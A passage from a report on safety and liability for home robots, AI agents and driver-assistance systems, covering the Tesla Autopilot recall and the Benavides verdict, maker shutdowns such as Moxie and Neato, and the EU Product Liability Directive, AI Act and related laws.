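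The public has not seen Tesla's answer. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company requested confidentiality for its entire first response. In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla more time for part of the remaining work. The agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. California's motor vehicle department had objected that the name was misleading, and NHTSA had warned that it could make drivers trust the system too much. The change encouraged owners to use a paid system that also needs a driver's supervision.

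The recall does show that an update can reach nearly all the cars it is meant for. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had completed the recall on 90% of the cars by the first report, in May 2024, and almost 99% by the end of 2025. But if an update prevents only a tenth of the crashes in cars that receive it, installing it on 99% of cars still prevents only about a tenth of all the crashes. Most of Tesla's changes asked drivers to pay more attention, so they had the weaknesses of any other warning. An update could instead have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but some owners who used it carefully there would have lost the feature.

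Another option was to make supervision easier. NHTSA found that when a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering, while the rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. A maker planning such a correction should predict how many accidents it will prevent, test it on ordinary users and make it the default. NHTSA asked Tesla about all three in its letter.

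Updates can also fall short when there is no driver to misuse the system. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's recall of robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. More robotaxis on the road or better reporting might explain some of the later incidents, but the inquiry shows why a maker has to keep measuring safety after a fix.

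NHTSA was more satisfied with Tesla's corrections to Smart Summon, which lets owners move a car through a car park with a phone app. The agency closed that investigation in April 2026 after about 100 reported crashes and no reported injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that NHTSA judged six updates adequate and required no recall. The low speed kept the damage minor while Tesla was still making corrections. A maker that expects to learn from field data should set initial limits tight enough that early mistakes do little damage.

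### When the maker closes

Some makers do some of the supervising for the user, for example by filtering what a robot says to a child or responding when the robot calls for help. If the maker closes, that safeguard is lost. If remote staff had been preventing 80% of the accidents that would otherwise happen, the accident rate would rise fivefold when they left, even though the robot had not changed.

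Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, closed with very little notice. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied said that funding had fallen through at the last minute and that the robot could not function without the company's servers. Those servers also ran a filter to check that each conversation was suitable for children, according to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*.

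Stopping the robot was hard on the children but safe, because it could no longer raise unsuitable topics. Embodied then released software that let owners run Moxie from a server at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that the company's servers would close by 30 January, and that any robot without a final update and a working home server would then stop. Releasing the software was generous to families with the technical skill to use it, but it left parents to make sure that something still did the filter's job. A safety case for the home version would need its own evidence of that.

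Neato, which made robot vacuum cleaners, closed in 2023 and promised to keep its online services running for five years. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (October 2025) said the company was phasing them out, less than two and a half years after it closed. The robots still clean when someone starts them by hand, but heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud* reports that they lost app control, schedules and mapping. This is mostly an inconvenience with a vacuum cleaner, but it would be a safety problem with a heavier robot if the owner had used the map to keep it away from the stairs.

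Neato said it was ending the services early because security standards and regulations had changed and it could no longer run the old systems safely, according to an email quoted in Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned*. If so, keeping the promise might have exposed owners to attackers. Neato's parent company, Vorwerk, later offered European customers an exchange, which Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe* describes as voluntary and "without any legal obligation".

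A safety case should therefore list everything the maker's servers and staff do, and state what the product will do when each service ends.

| Service that ends | What the safety case should promise |
|---|---|
| Staff who answer a robot's calls for help | The robot refuses chores that it cannot finish or stop safely by itself. |
| A filter for conversations with children | The robot uses a tested filter stored on board, or stops talking. |
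| Maps and forbidden areas | The robot keeps them on board, and the owner can change them without the maker's app. |
| An automated check on an agent's actions | The agent can read files but not change them. |
| Security updates | The product disconnects from the internet and keeps only the functions that are safe offline. |
| Collection of injury reports | Another organisation takes over the reports and can warn owners. |

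The product has to make these changes by itself when it loses the service, because a bankrupt company may have nobody left to send a final update. A short internet failure should not trigger permanent changes, so the robot could suspend the affected functions at once and switch to its offline settings only after, say, 30 days without the service.

The maker also needs to set money aside where its creditors cannot take it. If the essential services cost $2 a month for each robot, five years would cost $120 a robot, or $1.2 million for 10,000 robots. That would pay for an orderly shutdown even if the company failed in its first year. Before the product goes on sale, the maker can test the whole arrangement by disconnecting robots in volunteers' homes from its servers, giving the volunteers no help, and recording what the robots and the families do.

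## Deciding who pays for harm

Even a product with a good safety case will sometimes hurt someone, and the injured person, the user, the maker or an insurer then has to bear the cost. Which of them pays depends on the country's law, and often on whether the user could have prevented the harm. Most of the rules are older than home robots and AI agents, and courts have had few chances to apply them to either.

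### The main rules

Suppose a robot mower cuts a visiting child's foot while its owner is indoors. The child's parents could sue the owner for negligence, but they would have to show that the owner had a duty to protect the child, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. An owner who had no chance to stop the mower was not careless for failing to stop it, so the parents would have to point to an earlier choice, such as starting the mower while children were in the garden. For an AI agent that deletes 400 files a second, that choice might be giving it access to the only copy of somebody else's work.

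Inexperience does not always excuse a bad choice. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and a judge might take the same view of a beginner flying a 30 kg drone.

The parents could also sue the maker. Under strict product liability, they must show that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Makers often argue that the user was the real cause of the injury, but this defense is much weaker when the user could have done nothing to prevent it.

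Many of these cases depend on whether the design was defective. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests used in Florida. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

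The invented safety case for a mower shows how much the second test can depend on the user. For every million mowers used with nobody watching, better guards cut the number of injured children from ten a year to one. If a mower lasts ten years, the guards prevent 90 injuries. At an extra $10 a mower, each prevented injury costs about $111,000, which may well be less than the lifetime cost of a child's lost foot. If an attentive adult already prevented 90% of the accidents, the guards would prevent only nine injuries, at about $1.1 million each. A maker that wrongly assumes attentive supervision can therefore make a cheap safety feature look unreasonably expensive.

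A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that is not obvious. If the user could not have prevented the harm while using the product, the claim would fail unless a better warning would have persuaded them not to use it. Florida courts also generally reject a claim about a warning's content if the user never read it, unless the maker is to blame for that. Many users never open the manual, so a claim about the product's design usually suits them better.

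Courts then reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault:

*compensation = loss × (1 − victim's share of the fault)*

A user who was 20% at fault for their own $50,000 loss receives $40,000. Many American states give nothing to a victim who was more than half to blame. A victim's share of the fault should be close to zero for harm they could not have prevented, but a court may still count an earlier mistake, such as switching off a safety setting. Even a bystander who did nothing wrong can lose out in Florida, where each wrongdoer generally pays only its own share, so the bystander has to collect from both the user and the maker.

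### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator and taken the car to 62 mph, above Autopilot's limit of 45 mph for that kind of road. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

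McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so the victims had a harder case than if the user had been unable to step in. But the court's order describes how little Tesla had done to stop him relying on Autopilot. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software allowed it on the road where he crashed. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention. He could restore it by parking and shifting back into drive, and on average he did so within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian but neither braked nor sounded an alarm.

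Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause and McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of anything as obvious as the danger of distracted driving. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash, which might not be obvious to someone who thought of it as a "copilot", as McGee did. According to Stempel (2025), the warning claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble learning the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen. Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

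In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that McGee had settled with the victims separately and that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

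Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

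The verdict does not bind other juries. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts it with an earlier trial in which a jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash involving a driver who had been drinking. In Benavides, the victims were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise the system. A visitor hurt by a home robot would be in the same position.

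### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on strict liability. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 law still covers earlier products. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026.

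Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expecting to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the directive too. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

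Several of the new rules matter to untrained users:

- **Software is a product**, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so the developer of an AI agent can be strictly liable. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.
- **Foreseeable use includes some misuse.** The European Union gives the examples of a machine user who loses concentration and of the way children behave. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
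- **Liability continues while the maker can update the product.** A maker can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from an update under the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm it causes.
- **Courts can presume a defect.** They do so if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. They can also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.
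- **Only the victim's side can reduce the award.** A court may reduce compensation for the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, but not for the fault of a third party.

If a court had applied the last rule to the compensation in Benavides, Tesla would have owed the victims all $129 million instead of a third of it, and could then have tried to recover part from McGee. Tesla's total would still have been lower than it was, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

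### An invented accident with a home robot

A family in Hungary buys a new home robot in 2027. Two months later, an update lets it carry laundry. The manual tells an adult to watch the robot whenever a child is in the room, but the father starts it and goes to shower. The laundry basket blocks the robot's lower camera. The robot walks into a neighbour's four-year-old, who breaks an arm. The robot then drops the basket on the father's laptop. The father runs in, trips over the robot and sprains his wrist.

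The neighbours have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between the two. They know nothing about the camera, but once they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the robot's logs, the test results for the update and the safety case. If the maker claimed in the safety case that an attentive adult would reduce the risk, the neighbours' lawyer would ask what evidence supported that claim.

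The maker might point to the manual, but a warning does not cure a defect. It might argue that the robot was safe when it was sold, but the defect came from its own update. It might blame the father, but his fault does not reduce the child's compensation. The maker would probably have to pay for these losses:

| Loss | Does the maker pay? |
|---|---|
| The child's broken arm | Yes, in full |
| The father's sprained wrist | Yes, but the court may reduce the amount because he ignored the manual |
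| The laptop, used for work and at home | Yes |
| Family photos on the laptop | Yes, for the cost of recovering them, but nothing if a free backup exists |
| Work files on the laptop | No, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes |
| Damage to the robot itself | No, so the family has to rely on the warranty or sales law |

The father may still have to pay part of the compensation. Suppose the child's losses are €20,000 and a court finds him and the maker equally to blame. The maker pays the child the full amount, and the directive leaves it to national law whether the maker can then claim €10,000 from the father. If the child were his own, the directive's wording would lead to the same award, since a four-year-old is not responsible for her father, but a claim against him would take money back out of the same household. A country that wants to protect untrained users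 therefore also has to limit such claims.

### Consumers and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm. Organisations that deploy a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, the act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional activity. A care home with a high-risk robot would have to put a competent person in charge of it, but a family with the same robot would not.

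Exempting families is reasonable, because a legal duty would not make them competent, but nobody else takes over the duty. The act requires makers of high-risk systems to consider the knowledge and training they can expect the deployer to have. Read literally, this covers the care home but not the family. A clearer rule would require a maker selling to consumers to show that the system is safe without competent oversight.

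The gap has no practical effect yet because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which it had planned to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Many home robots and most AI agents may not count as high-risk. The European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims that a user was negligent still depend on national law.

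### Laws on autonomous behaviour in California and Britain

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers a retired person whose agent sent a damaging message as well as the agent's maker. Both can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or were only partly at fault. The argument about foresight is likely to help an untrained user most.

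Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the user more directly. When an approved car has its self-driving feature on, the person in charge generally commits no offence through the way it drives. The company that obtained the approval is responsible for the driving instead. The person must still take over when the car issues a proper request, and remains responsible for things like insurance. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

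This immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer pays people injured while an insured car is driving itself, and can then claim the money from the maker, so victims do not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. This arrangement would suit home robots well, but it depends on compulsory insurance and official approval of each type of vehicle, and home robots have neither.

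### When an AI agent makes the mistake

Terms of service for AI agents commonly make the user responsible for checking the agent's work and for what it does on their behalf, and limit the company's liability. In 2025, OpenAI's US terms capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees for the service, whichever was larger. An untrained user who accepts such terms agrees to supervise the agent without being able to do so.

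These terms do not bind other people whom the agent harms, because those people never agreed to them. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the new EU directive.

But the directive covers few of the losses that agents typically cause. It excludes data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately, so the law professor who lost a syllabus and the television production that lost its edit would have had no claim. It also excludes breaches of privacy and purely financial losses, such as money an agent spends on the wrong thing. American courts similarly often refuse product-liability claims for financial loss without injury or damage to other property. For most harm that agents cause, users therefore have to rely on the contract that the company wrote.

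Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which automated systems can form a binding contract, such as a purchase, even if no person reviewed it. An individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's automated system can cancel if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

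That protects someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website. It does not clearly protect someone whose agent orders 100, because the person made no error in dealing with the shop. A shop that shows a confirmation page has also offered a chance to correct the order, even if only the agent sees the page. The ordinary law of mistake may help, but seldom against a seller who had no reason to suspect a mistake. EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, including shoes but not concert tickets. Delaying the agent's order until the user has seen it would prevent more of these losses than either law.

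### Spray drift and power lines

When a spraying drone damages a neighbour's crop, the neighbour will usually claim against the farmer or the contractor who flew it. In many places the neighbour has to prove negligence, such as spraying in too much wind. Some American courts do not require this proof. In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), the Washington Supreme Court held a spraying company strictly liable after its helicopter contaminated an organic farm. A farmer who hires a contractor may still be liable, because some courts hold landowners responsible for dangerous work done on their behalf.

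A cut power line raises the same questions. In Germany, whoever keeps an aircraft, including a drone, generally has to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody proves they were at fault, and must carry insurance for it. This is convenient for the victim because the operator is easy to identify and chose to fly there. It is harder on an inexperienced farmer whose drone flew outside the boundary they had marked.

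The EU directive would do little to shift that cost to the maker. It compensates only people, not companies, and excludes property used only for professional purposes. A neighbour with burned skin or a ruined vegetable garden could claim against the maker of a defective drone, but the electricity company and the owner of a commercial orchard could not. They would claim against the farmer, who would have to sue the maker for breach of contract or negligence. The farmer would need a copy of the flight log as evidence.

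### Should the party best able to prevent the harm pay?

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a product whose users cannot supervise it, that is usually the maker.

For example, suppose each mower injury costs $500,000. With the original guards, ten injuries a year for every million mowers cost $5 a mower each year, or $50 over ten years. Better guards cost $10 a mower and reduce the ten-year injury cost to $5, so a maker that has to pay for injuries saves $35 by fitting them. If the owners pay instead, the maker saves $10 by keeping the original guards, and few buyers would know the difference.

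The usual objection to making manufacturers pay is that users will become careless. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with insurance and technology trade groups, warns that the Tesla verdict would turn makers into "insurers of all injuries related to their innovative products". The argument has some force for drivers, who can prevent many crashes. But the jury still assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee, the driver, and few parents would watch a toddler less closely around a mower because its maker might have to pay for an injury. The law can also keep users responsible for risks they understood and chose, such as those of installing a pirated app to remove a drone's limits.

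The maker will pass the cost on to buyers by raising prices. In the mower example, the price rises by at most $50, and without that increase the same cost would fall on a few injured families. Careful owners do end up paying for careless ones, which is unfair, but the unfairness is small compared with a ruinous bill for one household.

The Chamber's most serious concern is that makers will withhold useful products. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three technologies that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The braking might also have reacted to nonexistent hazards and caused rear-end collisions. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited evidence that at least two other carmakers already had a road restriction. Florida law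 and the EU directive also let makers base a defense on the technical knowledge of the time.

Still, liability can deter a product that would have prevented more harm than it caused, because the maker pays when the product injures people but earns nothing extra when it saves them. This matters more for a defibrillator than for a robot that folds laundry. For products that save lives, a government could cap damages or share the cost. The Chamber represents businesses that would pay less if Tesla won. Good measurements of how often liability has kept products off the market would be more persuasive than the Chamber's predictions.

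Some makers also cannot see how people use their products. The maker of a garage door opener may get no information from it after the sale, and a volunteer who publishes free software may not know who runs it. Tesla, by contrast, had a record of McGee's lockouts. The EU directive sensibly ties continued liability to the maker's control over updates. The risk is that courts will expect a maker with cameras in people's homes to watch those people more closely.

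The case for making the maker pay first is strong when the user could not have prevented the harm. It weakens as the user's real ability to prevent harm grows, and user tests are a far better guide to that ability than the terms of service.

### Insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the maker has gone bankrupt, as some robot makers have. When the maker is based outside the EU, the directive lets an injured person in the EU claim against the importer or certain other companies. It also allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody left to sue, but it does not require makers to carry insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the directive's newer liabilities, including lost data and psychological injury.

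Users should also check their own policies, because household liability insurance may pay when a robot hurts a visitor but may exclude drones, business use or damage to data. A maker's insurer can make products safer by asking for the safety case before it sets the premium. It stands to lose money if the safety case is wrong, so it has a better reason than most assessors to check it. But its first premiums for a new kind of robot will be partly guesswork, because it will have few accidents to learn from.
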